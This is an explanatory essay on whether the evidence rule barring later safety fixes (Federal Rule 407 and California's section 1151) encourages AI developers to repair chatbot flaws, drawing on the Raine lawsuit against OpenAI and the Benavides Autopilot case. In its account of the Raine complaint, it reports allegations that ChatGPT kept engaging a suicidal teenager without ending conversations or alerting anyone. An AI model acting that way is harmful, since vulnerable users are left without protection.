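# Does fear of liability discourage AI developers from fixing safety flaws?

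## The rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence

When a company makes its product safer after an accident, the injured person's lawyer may want to show the jury the change and argue that the company has effectively admitted the old version was dangerous. Companies that fear this argument enough may leave dangerous products unfixed. To reduce that fear, American courts apply the repair rule, which stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures as evidence of fault or defect. Lawyers call these "subsequent remedial measures", meaning steps taken after an injury that would have made it less likely if taken earlier. Federal courts apply the version in Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the states have their own versions.

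The rule developed in cases about railways and factory machines. It now matters to AI developers because people have begun to sue them over injuries and deaths, and because these companies constantly change their products. A safety fix may mean retraining the model, adding a filter or warning, limiting how people can use it, or withdrawing it.

### One death and one safeguard

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued the company in San Francisco on August 26, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that no safety device ever ended a conversation or notified his parents.

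OpenAI released parental controls less than five weeks after the suit. A parent can now link an account to a teenager's. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) presents the controls as part of an ongoing effort and does not mention the Raines. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) noted that the features came after the lawsuit.

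The parents complained that nobody alerted them, and a month later the company had built an alert. The family's lawyer could easily argue that if OpenAI could do it in September, it could have done it in March. OpenAI's lawyers would want the judge to keep that argument from the jury. A cautious lawyer at another AI company with a similar flaw but no lawsuit yet might then wonder whether to approve the safeguard.

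*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted thirteen new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Many of the private suits in California are now being handled together by one San Francisco judge, who was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers argue about what evidence jurors may hear much later in a case.

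### How an injury suit runs

A plaintiff begins a lawsuit by filing a complaint, which sets out unproven allegations against the defendant and the remedies the plaintiff wants. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* lists seven claims, demands a jury, and asks for both money and a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

The repair rule limits what jurors hear at trial, but it does not shield information from discovery, the earlier stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. In a case about a chatbot, those documents can include test results, engineers' messages and the history of changes to the model. Some communications, such as those with a lawyer, are privileged and can be withheld. The plaintiff's lawyer may well have read everything else about the repair long before trial.

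Before the trial, the two sides ask the judge to rule on disputed evidence. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable, and relevant evidence is normally admitted (Schuchard 2026, *Navigating the Boundaries*). The judge may still exclude it under Rule 403 if dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its value as proof. If evidence is proper for one purpose but improper for another, the judge can admit it with a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to consider it only for the proper purpose. Schuchard thinks misuse remains a strong possibility even then, which seems right, since jurors would have to avoid drawing an obvious conclusion from something they know.

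Finally, the jury decides whether the defendant is liable and for how much. Most suits settle before then, but the rulings on evidence still matter because both sides consider what a jury would have heard when they negotiate.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

The Raines rely on two theories of liability, and a later safeguard bears on each of them differently.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the jury asks how the company behaved, given what it knew or should have known. Strict liability is liability for harm from a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless, so the jury looks at the product. The Raines assert that ChatGPT is a product for this purpose, which a defendant can contest. They allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the design of a whole product line rather than a fault in one unit. Under the two California tests given in their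 complaint, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's inherent danger outweighs its benefits.

Both theories also support a claim for failure to warn. According to the complaint, strict liability requires a maker to warn of dangers that were known or knowable from the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The parents seek punitive damages as well as compensation. Juries award punitive damages to punish a defendant, typically for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

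A parental alert could help the plaintiffs on almost every one of these points. To show negligence, they could argue that a careful company would have had one already. To show a design defect, they could present it as a safer design for the jury to compare with the old one. If OpenAI had added a new warning instead, the plaintiffs could have used it to argue that the old warnings were inadequate.

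### What Rule 407 bars and what it allows

Under the text in the U.S. Code (2023), a plaintiff may not use a later measure to prove any of four things:

- negligence;
- culpable conduct, a wider term for blameworthy behavior;
- a defect in a product or its design;
- a need for a warning or instruction.

The wording was still current on November 5, 2026, according to Crushendo's *FRE 407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a study aid for law students. It doesn't mention the defendant's reason for making the change, so on its face it covers improvements a company made for commercial reasons as well as those it made out of remorse.

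"Measure" is also a broad term. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafted the rule noted that courts had applied the principle to repairs, new safety devices, changes in company rules and the firing of employees. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of an evidence treatise, adds ignition interlocks on later Mercedes models, a fence beside a creek, a railroad's memorandum about where to leave its cars near a crossing, and a revised warning label on a medical cooling device. A new filter on a chatbot seems to fit the same category.

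The rule's second half limits this protection by letting a court admit the same evidence for other purposes. One is impeachment, meaning an attack on a witness's credibility. A court may also admit the evidence to prove that the defendant owned or controlled the thing that did the harm, or that a precaution was feasible (the feasibility exception), but only if the defendant disputes the point. The committee gave two examples. In a plane crash case, an appeals court approved the use of Boeing's later redesign of an alternator shaft to show that a safer design was possible. In another case, a court admitted a road contractor's later warning signs to show that the contractor controlled that stretch of road. So if an OpenAI witness told a federal jury that nobody could have built a parental alert in early 2025, the plaintiffs would have a good argument for introducing evidence of the September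 alert.

The Raines, however, are in a California court, and California's rule gives a defendant less protection against strict liability claims than Rule 407 does.

### The reasons for the rule

*Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) traces the principle, which is older than any legal code, to an English railway case of 1869. Baron Bramwell, one of the judges, refused to treat a new precaution as evidence against the people who took it. He said that doing so would mean calling the world "foolish before" merely because it "gets wiser as it gets older."

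American courts at first allowed later repairs as evidence of fault. In a case about a railroad that had moved its track farther from some buildings after an accident, a Pennsylvania court asked, if the old position had not increased the danger, "why was it moved?" A juror today would ask roughly the same question about a change to a chatbot. But opinion shifted, and in an 1883 case about a repaired railway switch, the Minnesota Supreme Court overruled its earlier decisions. The court reasoned that a person may have taken all the care the law required and still add safeguards after an unexpected accident, and that a more careful person is more likely to do so. Treating the safeguard as a confession, it said, "virtually holds out an inducement for continued negligence."

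Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Columbia and Puget Sound Railroad Company v. Hawthorne* (1892). A pulley weighing about fifty pounds had fallen on a sawmill worker. According to the worker's evidence, only a nut held the pulley on its shaft, and the nut's thread ran the same way as the pulley turned, so running the machine could unscrew it. A witness testified that the company afterward put a rod through the shaft with nuts on the end and set planks underneath to catch anything that fell. The trial judge believed the law plainly allowed this testimony, and the jury awarded $10,000. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that taking a precaution against future accidents is not an admission of responsibility for a past one, and that evidence of the precaution distracts jurors and prejudices them against the defendant. The justices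 could find only two states, Pennsylvania and Kansas, that allowed such evidence.

Model codes of 1942 and 1953 included the principle, and Congress enacted it as Rule 407 in 1975. The committee's note gives two grounds. The first, which is Bramwell's, is that a repair is weak proof of earlier fault because it is equally consistent with a pure accident or the victim's own carelessness. The committee admitted that this ground would not be enough by itself, since the inference of fault "is still a possible one," and jurors may ordinarily weigh possible inferences. The second ground, which the committee called "more impressive," is the policy of encouraging people to make things safer, or at least not discouraging them from doing so.

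The concession about the first ground seems right, since a repair is relevant evidence, and in the sawmill case it was strong evidence. The argument for exclusion on this ground is that jurors are likely to give a repair too much weight. A study that Schuchard cites found that evidence of later measures substantially raises the likelihood of a finding of liability, though it also suggested that juries might blame a defendant less for having made the repair, and reduce the damages. Some courts have still relied on weak relevance alone. Boyko and Vacca cite a federal appeals court that did so in 1983, in a case about an explosion after a gas leak, while acknowledging that other courts relied on the policy ground.

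The second ground is the main justification for the rule, and it rests on a guess that some defendants would otherwise leave a known hazard in place for fear of the jury. The treatise's section *§ 13.02 Rationale* gives a reason to doubt this. After one accident, the victim of a second can use the first to prove that the owner had notice of the danger, so a lawyer would presumably advise the owner to make the repair. If lawyers do advise this, the rule protects many repairs that owners would have made anyway. The committee cited no evidence either way.

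The 1975 text mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct. Plaintiffs who sued under strict liability could argue that the rule did not apply because they were not trying to prove fault, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether to accept this argument. According to Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses*, the rules committee decided to settle the disagreement in 1993. The amendment took effect in December 1997. It barred the use of later measures to prove a product defect or a missing warning, as most of the appeals courts already did, and clarified that the rule covers only measures taken after the injury. A 2011 rewording changed only the style. Many states never adopted the 1997 additions.

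### Fixing, finding out and telling

People who say that liability discourages safety often have several fears in mind at once. Rule 407 speaks to one of them.

That one is the fear of making the fix. A developer that knows its chatbot handles talk of suicide badly must decide whether to retrain it, even though a plaintiff may later point to the retraining. The rule's drafters had this kind of decision in mind.

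A company has to find a flaw before it can fix it. After a death, a careful company would pull the conversation logs, test the model on similar conversations, and write down what went wrong and who had known. None of that makes the product safer until somebody acts on it, and courts have generally been unwilling to treat a post-accident review as a remedial measure. The rule may therefore protect a new filter but not the report explaining why it was needed. A developer could be quite willing to fix its model and still prefer not to investigate and record how long the problem had existed. This hardly matters when the defect is easy to see, such as a nut that has fallen off a pulley. But with a language model, diagnosis may be most of the work, and a company that skips it may end up with a worse fix.

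The law can treat telling customers about a defect differently from repairing it. The clearest example is the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, which repeats the federal protection for repairs but makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible against the manufacturer to prove the defect. A company that repairs its product and also writes to customers that the version they bought was defective has therefore given them evidence, even though the repair itself is still protected.

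OpenAI's conduct shows how closely a fix and a statement about the flaw can be linked. On the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Government, the company published a post outlining safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The parental controls it released later are a measure in the ordinary sense of the word. The post is a statement about what the existing safeguards lacked, and it is harder to say whether the repair rule covers it. A lawyer worried only about the jury might have advised OpenAI to release the controls and say nothing. Parents would then not have known to turn them on, and other developers whose chatbots had the same weakness would have had one less warning.

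## Deciding whether a change to an AI system is protected

Whether a court will keep a safety fix from the jury depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Is the change a measure, or is it an investigation, a report or a public statement?
2. Did it come after this plaintiff's injury?
3. Does it need a connection with that injury, and does it have one?
4. Did the defendant make the change, and did it have a choice?
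5. What does the plaintiff want to prove with it?

A federal judge in Miami, Beth Bloom, dealt with several of these in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash in 2019. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Autopilot is not a chatbot, but Tesla can alter it remotely in cars that customers already own, much as an AI developer can alter a model that people are already using. Bloom's rulings on Tesla's later changes are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine* of June 30, 2025, two weeks before the trial began. (A motion in limine is a request for a ruling on evidence before the jury hears it.)

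### Measures, and statements about measures

Most of what an AI developer would call a safety fix is a remedial measure, and withdrawing a model should count as one too. Carver (2000), in *Subsequent Remedial Measures 2000 and Beyond*, noted that defendants invoke the rule less often for recalls than for changes to a product line. But in *Benavides* the plaintiffs accepted that Tesla's recall might be a remedial measure, and argued instead about the purposes for which they could use it as evidence.

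The change must also be one that would have made the earlier injury less likely. This is easy to see with a fence, but a new version of a language model may behave differently in thousands of ways, and its developer may not know whether it would have handled the plaintiff's conversations any better. As Bloom's order explains, the side seeking to exclude evidence before trial must show that it is inadmissible on every relevant ground. So a developer would probably have to test the old and new versions on similar conversations and show the judge that the new one gives fewer dangerous replies. "Less likely" is a low standard, which suits a system whose answers vary from one attempt to the next, but an update that only made the model cheaper to run would not meet it.

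It is harder to decide whether the documents related to a fix are protected. A developer that changes how its chatbot handles talk of suicide may produce an incident review, test results, a release note, a blog post and many messages between engineers. Courts generally do not protect investigations and reports, though some internal reviews may be privileged.

The Model Code of 1942, which Boyko and Vacca reproduce, was broader than Rule 407. It also excluded evidence of "the adoption of a plan requiring that such a precaution be taken." The drafters of Rule 407 worked from a later model rule that mentioned only measures. OpenAI's post of August 26, 2025, which outlined safeguards the company hoped to improve, looks more like a plan than a measure. Under the 1942 wording, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reasonable argument for keeping the post from a jury. Under Rule 407, they would have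 to persuade a judge that announcing a fix is part of making it.

That argument is stronger for some sentences than for others. Users need to know that a new parental control exists and how to turn it on, so a notice telling them this is close to being part of the control. They can use the control without reading a paragraph about how badly the old version performed. A judge could show jurors that paragraph and black out the notice, but the same sentence often contains both kinds of information. For example, "the model now refuses" announces the change and implies that the model didn't refuse before.

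### Which user came to harm, and when

Rule 407 protects a fix only in lawsuits over injuries that happened before it. Suppose a developer adds a self-harm filter to its chatbot on June 1. Ana was harmed on May 10. Ben is harmed on June 20 while using a tutoring app that still runs on an older version without the filter. Ana cannot use the filter to prove that the chatbot was defective. Ben can use it for that purpose because the developer added it before he was harmed. His lawyer will argue that the developer recognized the danger, built the remedy and left it out of the version Ben was using.

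A railway switch usually had one accident and then one repair. But when a developer updates its model every few weeks, some users are harmed before each fix and others after it, so the fix is protected in some users' lawsuits and can be used as evidence in others. If Ana and Ben went to trial together, the judge would have to tell jurors to consider the filter in his case and ignore it in hers. Jurors seem less likely to follow this kind of limiting instruction than any other, which would be a good reason to hold two trials.

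This seems fair to the developer, because a company that has a remedy and withholds it from some users should have to explain why. A partial release therefore carries its own risk. If the filter reaches everyone on June 1, few people will be in Ben's position apart from those whom the filter fails, but there may be many if business customers can stay on older versions for a year.

A developer that removes the filter in August because users find it annoying is in an even worse position. The removal made injury more likely, so it is not a remedial measure no matter who sues, and a person harmed in September can show the jury both the filter and its removal.

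The two dates are not always easy to establish. Until 1997, Rule 407 applied to measures taken "after an event," and Carver reported that some courts extended this to changes that a manufacturer made before the accident. The amended rule refers to an injury or harm, so a fix made after someone starts using a product but before it causes harm is not protected in federal court. According to Boyko and Vacca, the reasoning was that manufacturers would not be deterred from making repairs if no accident had happened. Most states still had the older wording when the two wrote in 2007, so the point may be open to argument there.

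Harm from a chatbot may also build up slowly. A teenager might talk to one for seven months, growing more isolated and distressed, before attempting suicide. If the developer released a safeguard in the fifth month, its lawyers would want to date the harm from the early weeks, so that the safeguard came afterward, while the family would date it from the attempt. The words "injury or harm" give the developer some support, but if the family is suing over the attempt or a death, that is the injury in the case, so the family probably has the better argument.

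### Updates that nobody made because of the injury

Boyko and Vacca's article is about a gap between the rule's text and its purpose. In their example, a manufacturer adds a guard to an industrial machine to compete with rival models, not knowing that a man was injured on the unguarded version a week earlier. Read literally, the rule bars him from using the guard to prove a defect, because it was added after his injury. But the rule exists mainly to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs, and this manufacturer did not know of any injury it could be sued over. They say the problem is common in cases about toxic substances, where a diagnosis may come more than a decade after exposure and the maker may have improved the product or its warnings in between.

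An AI developer's routine update raises the same difficulty over a shorter period. Suppose the developer decided in April to add a filter on June 1, Ana was harmed in May, and her parents first wrote to the company in August. Read literally, the rule excludes evidence of the filter from Ana's trial. A reading based on the rule's purpose might admit it, because the developer could not have had Ana in mind when it added the filter.

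However, the argument from purpose is weaker for a chatbot than for the machine guard. A manufacturer that adds a guard to keep up with its competitors may never think about lawsuits, but a developer that is changing how its model responds to suicidal users surely does. It has so many users that it can assume the flaw has already hurt someone, so its lawyers can have the fear that the rule is meant to relieve without knowing of any particular plaintiff.

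A test based on knowledge would also be very hard to apply. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages. A court would have to decide whether a company knows about a conversation that its software flagged but no employee read. The developer would be tempted to give different answers at different stages of the same trial, claiming it knew of the injury early to keep its fix from the jury, then claiming it knew nothing to avoid punitive damages.

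Federal courts disagree on the broader question of whether a change must be connected to the plaintiff's injury at all. McQuillan's *Limiting Limited Liability* contrasts two medical device cases.

Denise Chlopek used a cooling device continuously after foot surgery, and it damaged the tissue around her toe so badly that a doctor had to amputate most of the toe. The manufacturer later changed the label to caution against continuous use for more than twelve hours a day. Chlopek argued that the rule should not cover the change because it had nothing to do with safety or with her injury. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the manufacturer's motive was "irrelevant." The court excluded the change from evidence because it came after her injury and made such injuries less likely.

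Steven Johns sued the makers of a hernia mesh after he needed further operations to remove it. The makers wanted to exclude evidence of various things they had done since his surgery. In 2021 Judge Edmund Sargus, of a federal trial court in Ohio, refused. He read the rule as requiring "some sort of causal connection or nexus" between the event that caused the injury and the later measure. Without that requirement, he wrote, the rule would have "no logical limit" and could cover something a company did ten years later.

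McQuillan sides with Sargus. On this view, a measure that nobody intended as a remedy is hardly remedial, and a defendant who loses the protection of Rule 407 can still object that the evidence is irrelevant or, under Rule 403, unfairly prejudicial. But Rule 403 offers limited protection, because Bloom's order in *Benavides*, following earlier decisions, treats exclusion under that rule as "an extraordinary remedy" for judges to use sparingly. A lawyer advising on a fix therefore cannot promise that a judge will exclude evidence of it years later.

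Requiring a connection between a change and an injury would force an AI developer to prove why it made each change. The best proof would often be the incident review, which the rule does not protect. If the company had announced its fix without mentioning any injury, as OpenAI did with its parental controls, the plaintiff would quote the announcement against it. A developer that fixed a flaw because its engineers noticed it would also get less protection than one that waited until somebody was harmed. The Seventh Circuit's reading in *Chlopek* avoids these problems because a judge needs only the dates and the effect of the change. Under that reading, the rule will cover years of safety improvements to a product that is constantly revised, which seems acceptable if the aim is to get flaws fixed. But *Chlopek* binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit. Elsewhere, a routine update is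 probably, but not certainly, protected.

### Orders from regulators and fixes by other companies

Rule 407 does not specify who must take the remedial measure, or whether they must take it willingly. Courts have mostly decided both questions by looking at the rule's purpose, and the results favor plaintiffs.

Courts have generally declined to protect a defendant from evidence of a change that someone else made. Someone who isn't being sued has no reason to put off a repair for fear that a jury will hold it against the defendant. This matters for AI because a single product often has several makers. Suppose a small company builds a companionship app on a large developer's model, a user is harmed, and the large developer retrains the model. If the family sues both companies, the developer can invoke the rule. If the family sues only the app company, evidence of the retraining may well be admitted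 because an outsider did it, even though the app company had no control over it.

The retraining may also be used as evidence that the developer controlled the chatbot, if the developer disputes that it did. If it argues that the app company decided how the chatbot behaved, the family can answer that the developer changed that behavior within a week. A developer that plans to blame its business customers should therefore expect to have to explain its own updates.

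Courts have often taken a similar view of changes that a government agency forces on a company, because evidence law can't discourage a company from making a change it has no choice about. The Raines want a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards. If OpenAI installed them only after the court ordered it to, someone who was injured before then and sued later would have a decent argument that the rule did not apply. A developer that expects such an order therefore has some reason to act before the court issues it.

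Most cases will fall between a voluntary change and an ordered one, because companies usually negotiate with regulators. In Tesla's recall, for example, the company filed a report on the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, and the agency itself concluded that the defect existed in every model and software version. The plaintiffs could have argued that the recall was not really voluntary, but Bloom's ruling concerns what they could use the recall to prove, not whether it was voluntary.

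### What the jury may use a fix to prove

On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

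By the time of the trial, two claims remained, for defective design and failure to warn, along with a demand for punitive damages. In December 2023, more than four and a half years after the crash, Tesla had recalled its cars by sending them a software update that, among other things, made Autopilot alert drivers more often. Tesla asked Bloom to keep the jury from hearing about the recall or any other change made to Autopilot after the crash.

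The plaintiffs offered the recall to show that it had been feasible for Tesla to fix the alleged problems at the time, and Bloom allowed it for that purpose. Tesla maintained that Autopilot was state of the art. Bloom took this to mean that feasibility was "plainly in dispute," and held that the plaintiffs could respond with evidence of it.

This is a generous reading of what Tesla was denying. A company can maintain that its product was as good as any on the market without claiming that nobody could have improved it. A recall in late 2023 is also fairly weak evidence of what Tesla could have done in early 2019. The exceptions in Rule 407 come from a code proposed in Missouri, which, according to Boyko and Vacca, referred to feasibility "at the time of or prior to the occurrence." The federal rule omits those words, but a judge can still ask how much a later fix proves about what was feasible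 earlier. Timing could be decisive for language models, because a technique that nobody had may be used by every developer a year later.

In footnote 10, Bloom described the matter as largely moot because Tesla said in its reply that it "does not dispute the feasibility of the subsequent change." The footnote fits poorly with the text above it, since the feasibility exception applies only when feasibility is disputed. Once Tesla conceded feasibility, the plaintiffs no longer had to prove it, so this exception gave them no reason to tell the jury about the recall. The ruling is probably best read as conditional, meaning the recall could be admitted if Tesla went back on its concession at trial. Pretrial rulings are provisional anyway, and either side may ask the judge to reconsider once the evidence is in.

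The concession was also narrow, covering only the update that Tesla had sent out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in the case, lists three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in places like the crash site, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla could admit that more frequent alerts were feasible and still deny that it could have built any of these three in 2019.

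An AI developer can likewise concede in writing, before trial, that it could have shipped the filter in March, and then defend its decision not to, for example by arguing that the filter blocked too many harmless conversations. The plaintiff no longer has to prove that a safer design was available, and the jury does not learn that the developer later adopted it. But the developer's witnesses must stay consistent with the concession. If one of them tells jurors that the March version was the safest anyone could have made, that reopens the question of feasibility and also gives the plaintiff a reason to use the fix to impeach the witness.

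Bloom treated the other changes to Autopilot differently, holding that they were remedial measures and that the plaintiffs could not use them to prove Tesla's culpability. The plaintiffs had offered these changes for a different purpose than the recall. They wanted to support punitive damages by showing how Tesla reacted, or failed to react, once it had notice of the defect. Nothing in the order suggests that the changes themselves were different in kind from the recall.

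On that point, Bloom granted part of the plaintiffs' request. They could introduce evidence that Tesla had notice of a defect and failed to make changes, because a failure to act is not a measure and Rule 407 does not cover it. But any earlier crashes they used to prove notice had to be substantially similar to this one, and the evidence had to bear on harm to these plaintiffs. The second condition allowed evidence of inaction before the crash, but it seems to leave little room for what Tesla failed to do after April 2019, since that cannot have hurt Benavides Leon or Angulo.

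The ruling gives a developer a reason to fix the flaws it discovers. The rule limits how people already injured can use a repair as evidence against the developer. But if the developer knows about a flaw and does nothing, the next person harmed can cite the delay as a ground for punitive damages.

### Two more weeks of rulings, and the verdict

The plaintiffs soon returned to the question of earlier crashes. On July 13 Bloom admitted evidence of three and excluded the rest. A week later, during the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) admitted more of this evidence. Two parts of the order matter to anyone who updates software, though it does not revisit the recall.

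NHTSA had compiled a report on 211 frontal crashes. Bloom now allowed the plaintiffs to use those that came before the Key Largo crash, but only to show that Tesla had notice, which requires less similarity between crashes. To find that the crashes shared a defect, she relied partly on Tesla's 2023 defect report to NHTSA, which described driver inattention as a problem for all Tesla models with any version of Autopilot. The recall paperwork therefore helped the plaintiffs introduce crashes from years before the recall. This was different from reading the report to the jury, because a judge deciding what to admit may consider material that jurors never see. But it still shows that Rule 407 does little to protect the written explanation of a fix.

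Normally, a manufacturer's knowledge matters only up to the time it makes or sells the product, because it no longer controls the product after that. But in footnote 5, Bloom observed that Tesla could have updated Autopilot's driver monitoring at almost any time before the crash, so what it learned after McGee bought the car might also be relevant. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can change the chatbot for every user on any day, so a plaintiff can ask why it didn't make the change on any particular day.

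In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was roughly $43 million of about $129 million, according to Electrek, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favor or a new trial. It objected to evidence rulings on crash data, public statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and the other accidents, but not to the ruling on the recall, which suggests that Tesla did not think that ruling was why it lost. Bloom denied the request in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

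Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argued in a brief that jurors will judge a 2019 car by what cars can do now. Florida law requires the jury to apply the standards of the time of manufacture, but the groups doubt that jurors can do this in a fast-moving industry.

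They are arguing for their members' interests, but the worry is reasonable, and for AI it points to a limit on any rule of evidence. A judge can forbid a lawyer to mention that a developer retrained its chatbot after a death, but many of the jurors will have the retrained version on their phones, and some will know well how it responds to a person in distress.

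## Finding which court's rule applies

Judge Bloom applied Rule 407 to Tesla's software changes because *Benavides* was in federal court. In a California state court, plaintiffs suing under strict liability could have used those changes as direct proof that Autopilot was defective.

The difference matters to AI developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and many of the people suing over chatbots have filed in its state courts. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the February order that first joined the ChatGPT suits covered twelve cases. That order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), moved suits filed in Los Angeles to San Francisco.

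### California and the broken gear box

California's repair rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, makes evidence of a later safety measure "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*). The section does not mention product defects or warnings.

In November 1964 Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, a vehicle made by International Harvester, when it left a canyon road at 10 to 15 miles an hour and fell 500 feet. Afterward the gear box was found broken. Ault's experts said its aluminum had failed from metal fatigue while the Scout was still on the road. The company said the gear box broke during the fall, and blamed the accident on the driver or a collapse of the roadway. Three years after the accident, International Harvester began making the gear box from malleable iron. The jury heard about the change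 and awarded Ault $700,000.

Mosk (1974), writing for six of the seven justices of the California Supreme Court, upheld the verdict in *Ault v. International Harvester Co*. His first argument was about the words "negligence" and "culpable" in section 1151. A plaintiff who sues under strict liability has to prove a defect, but doesn't have to prove negligence or the blame that "culpable" implies.

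His second argument was about incentives. Mosk accepted that a landowner with a hole in the sidewalk might put off filling it if a jury could hear about the repair. But he thought it "manifestly unrealistic" to expect the same of a company that makes tens of thousands of units. By delaying a repair to keep one piece of evidence out of one case, such a company would risk many more lawsuits and damage to its public image. He also quoted a law review note's point that a jury's finding of a defect can be used in the next suit over a similar product, so a maker that changes nothing may find each case harder to defend than the last. If the company is going to make the repair anyway, excluding the evidence only shields it from liability.

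Justice Clark dissented. He read "culpable conduct" to include any breach of a legal duty, including the duty not to sell a defective product. He also thought product changes were weak evidence, since carmakers introduce hundreds of them every year to cut costs or improve sales. The first jury had deadlocked, and Clark believed Ault won the second trial because of the constant emphasis on the new gear box.

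Clark made another argument that also counts against the federal rule. Because section 1151 admits evidence of later measures for other purposes, a company deciding whether to make a repair can't know whether a jury will hear about it. He concluded that the rule does little to encourage repairs, and that the weakness of the evidence is a better reason for it. He was probably right about the uncertainty, since a lawyer advising on a chatbot filter today can say which uses of the evidence the rule forbids but can't predict which issues will be in dispute at a trial three years away.

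### The courts that disagreed

Forrest Flaminio had owned his Honda motorcycle for three days when it began to wobble and ran off the road, leaving him paraplegic. He wanted to show the jury two blueprints that he said proved Honda had later thickened the front struts by two millimeters to reduce wobble. In *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co., Ltd* (Posner, 1984), the Seventh Circuit held that Rule 407 barred the blueprints, even though the rule then mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct.

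Posner answered the incentive argument by arguing that another accident may be unlikely, while the person already injured is quite likely to sue and to make "devastating use" of a repair. A company could so have more to lose by fixing the product than by leaving it alone. Wisconsin's supreme court had reasoned, much as Mosk did, that a mass producer saves money by fixing a defect early. Posner replied that "the effects of scale are symmetrical." A company with more products in use prevents more future claims by fixing them, but it also has more past claims in which the fix could be used against it.

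This answers Mosk's point about lawsuits well. It is a weaker answer to his point about public image, because leaving a known hazard in place usually looks worse than repairing it. Posner's assumption that another accident is unlikely may also suit motorcycles better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, where the same flaw could hurt someone else within days. Neither judge cited data on what manufacturers do, and the answer for each developer depends on the sums at stake.

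Posner also argued that strict liability is not very different from negligence in a design case. Both usually require weighing the danger of a design against the cost of avoiding it. If a company could not have prevented the accident at a reasonable cost, it will probably make no repair, and there will be no repair evidence to exclude. If it could have, fear that a repair will be used as evidence against it may discourage the company from making one under either theory.

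The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted a similar view in *Kallio v. Ford Motor Co.* (Kelley, 1987). Robert Kallio had moved his pickup's shift lever to what he thought was "park" and climbed out with the engine running. The truck slipped into reverse and ran over his legs. Ford changed the design in 1980 and wrote to owners in 1981 to remind them how to park. Kelley declined to follow *Ault* because Minnesota, unlike California, judged a design by nearly the same test as negligence. He wrote that manufacturers would do more to protect the public if they could correct a flaw without seeming to admit it.

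A Minnesota manufacturer got this protection only if it conceded that the later design had been feasible when it made the product. Ford had conceded this, so the trial judge was wrong to let the jury hear about the changes. Ford still lost, because Kelley found that the evidence of the changes could not have affected the result. Ford's own records showed that by 1971 it knew the problem was "occurring frequently in the field with high accident incidence." The same could easily happen to an AI developer whose engineers had been reporting a flaw for months before the fix.

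The 1997 amendment to Rule 407 adopted Posner's position, and the current text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Evid. 407* keeps that change. California has not made the same change to section 1151.

### Whether *Ault* still holds, and for warnings

The legislature has left the wording of section 1151 essentially unchanged since Mosk quoted it in 1974. Advocate's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*, an article for California trial lawyers, still cited *Ault* in 2022. No later decision appears to have overruled *Ault*, although the state's appellate courts don't seem to have reaffirmed it recently. A developer should assume that a trial judge in San Francisco will follow it.

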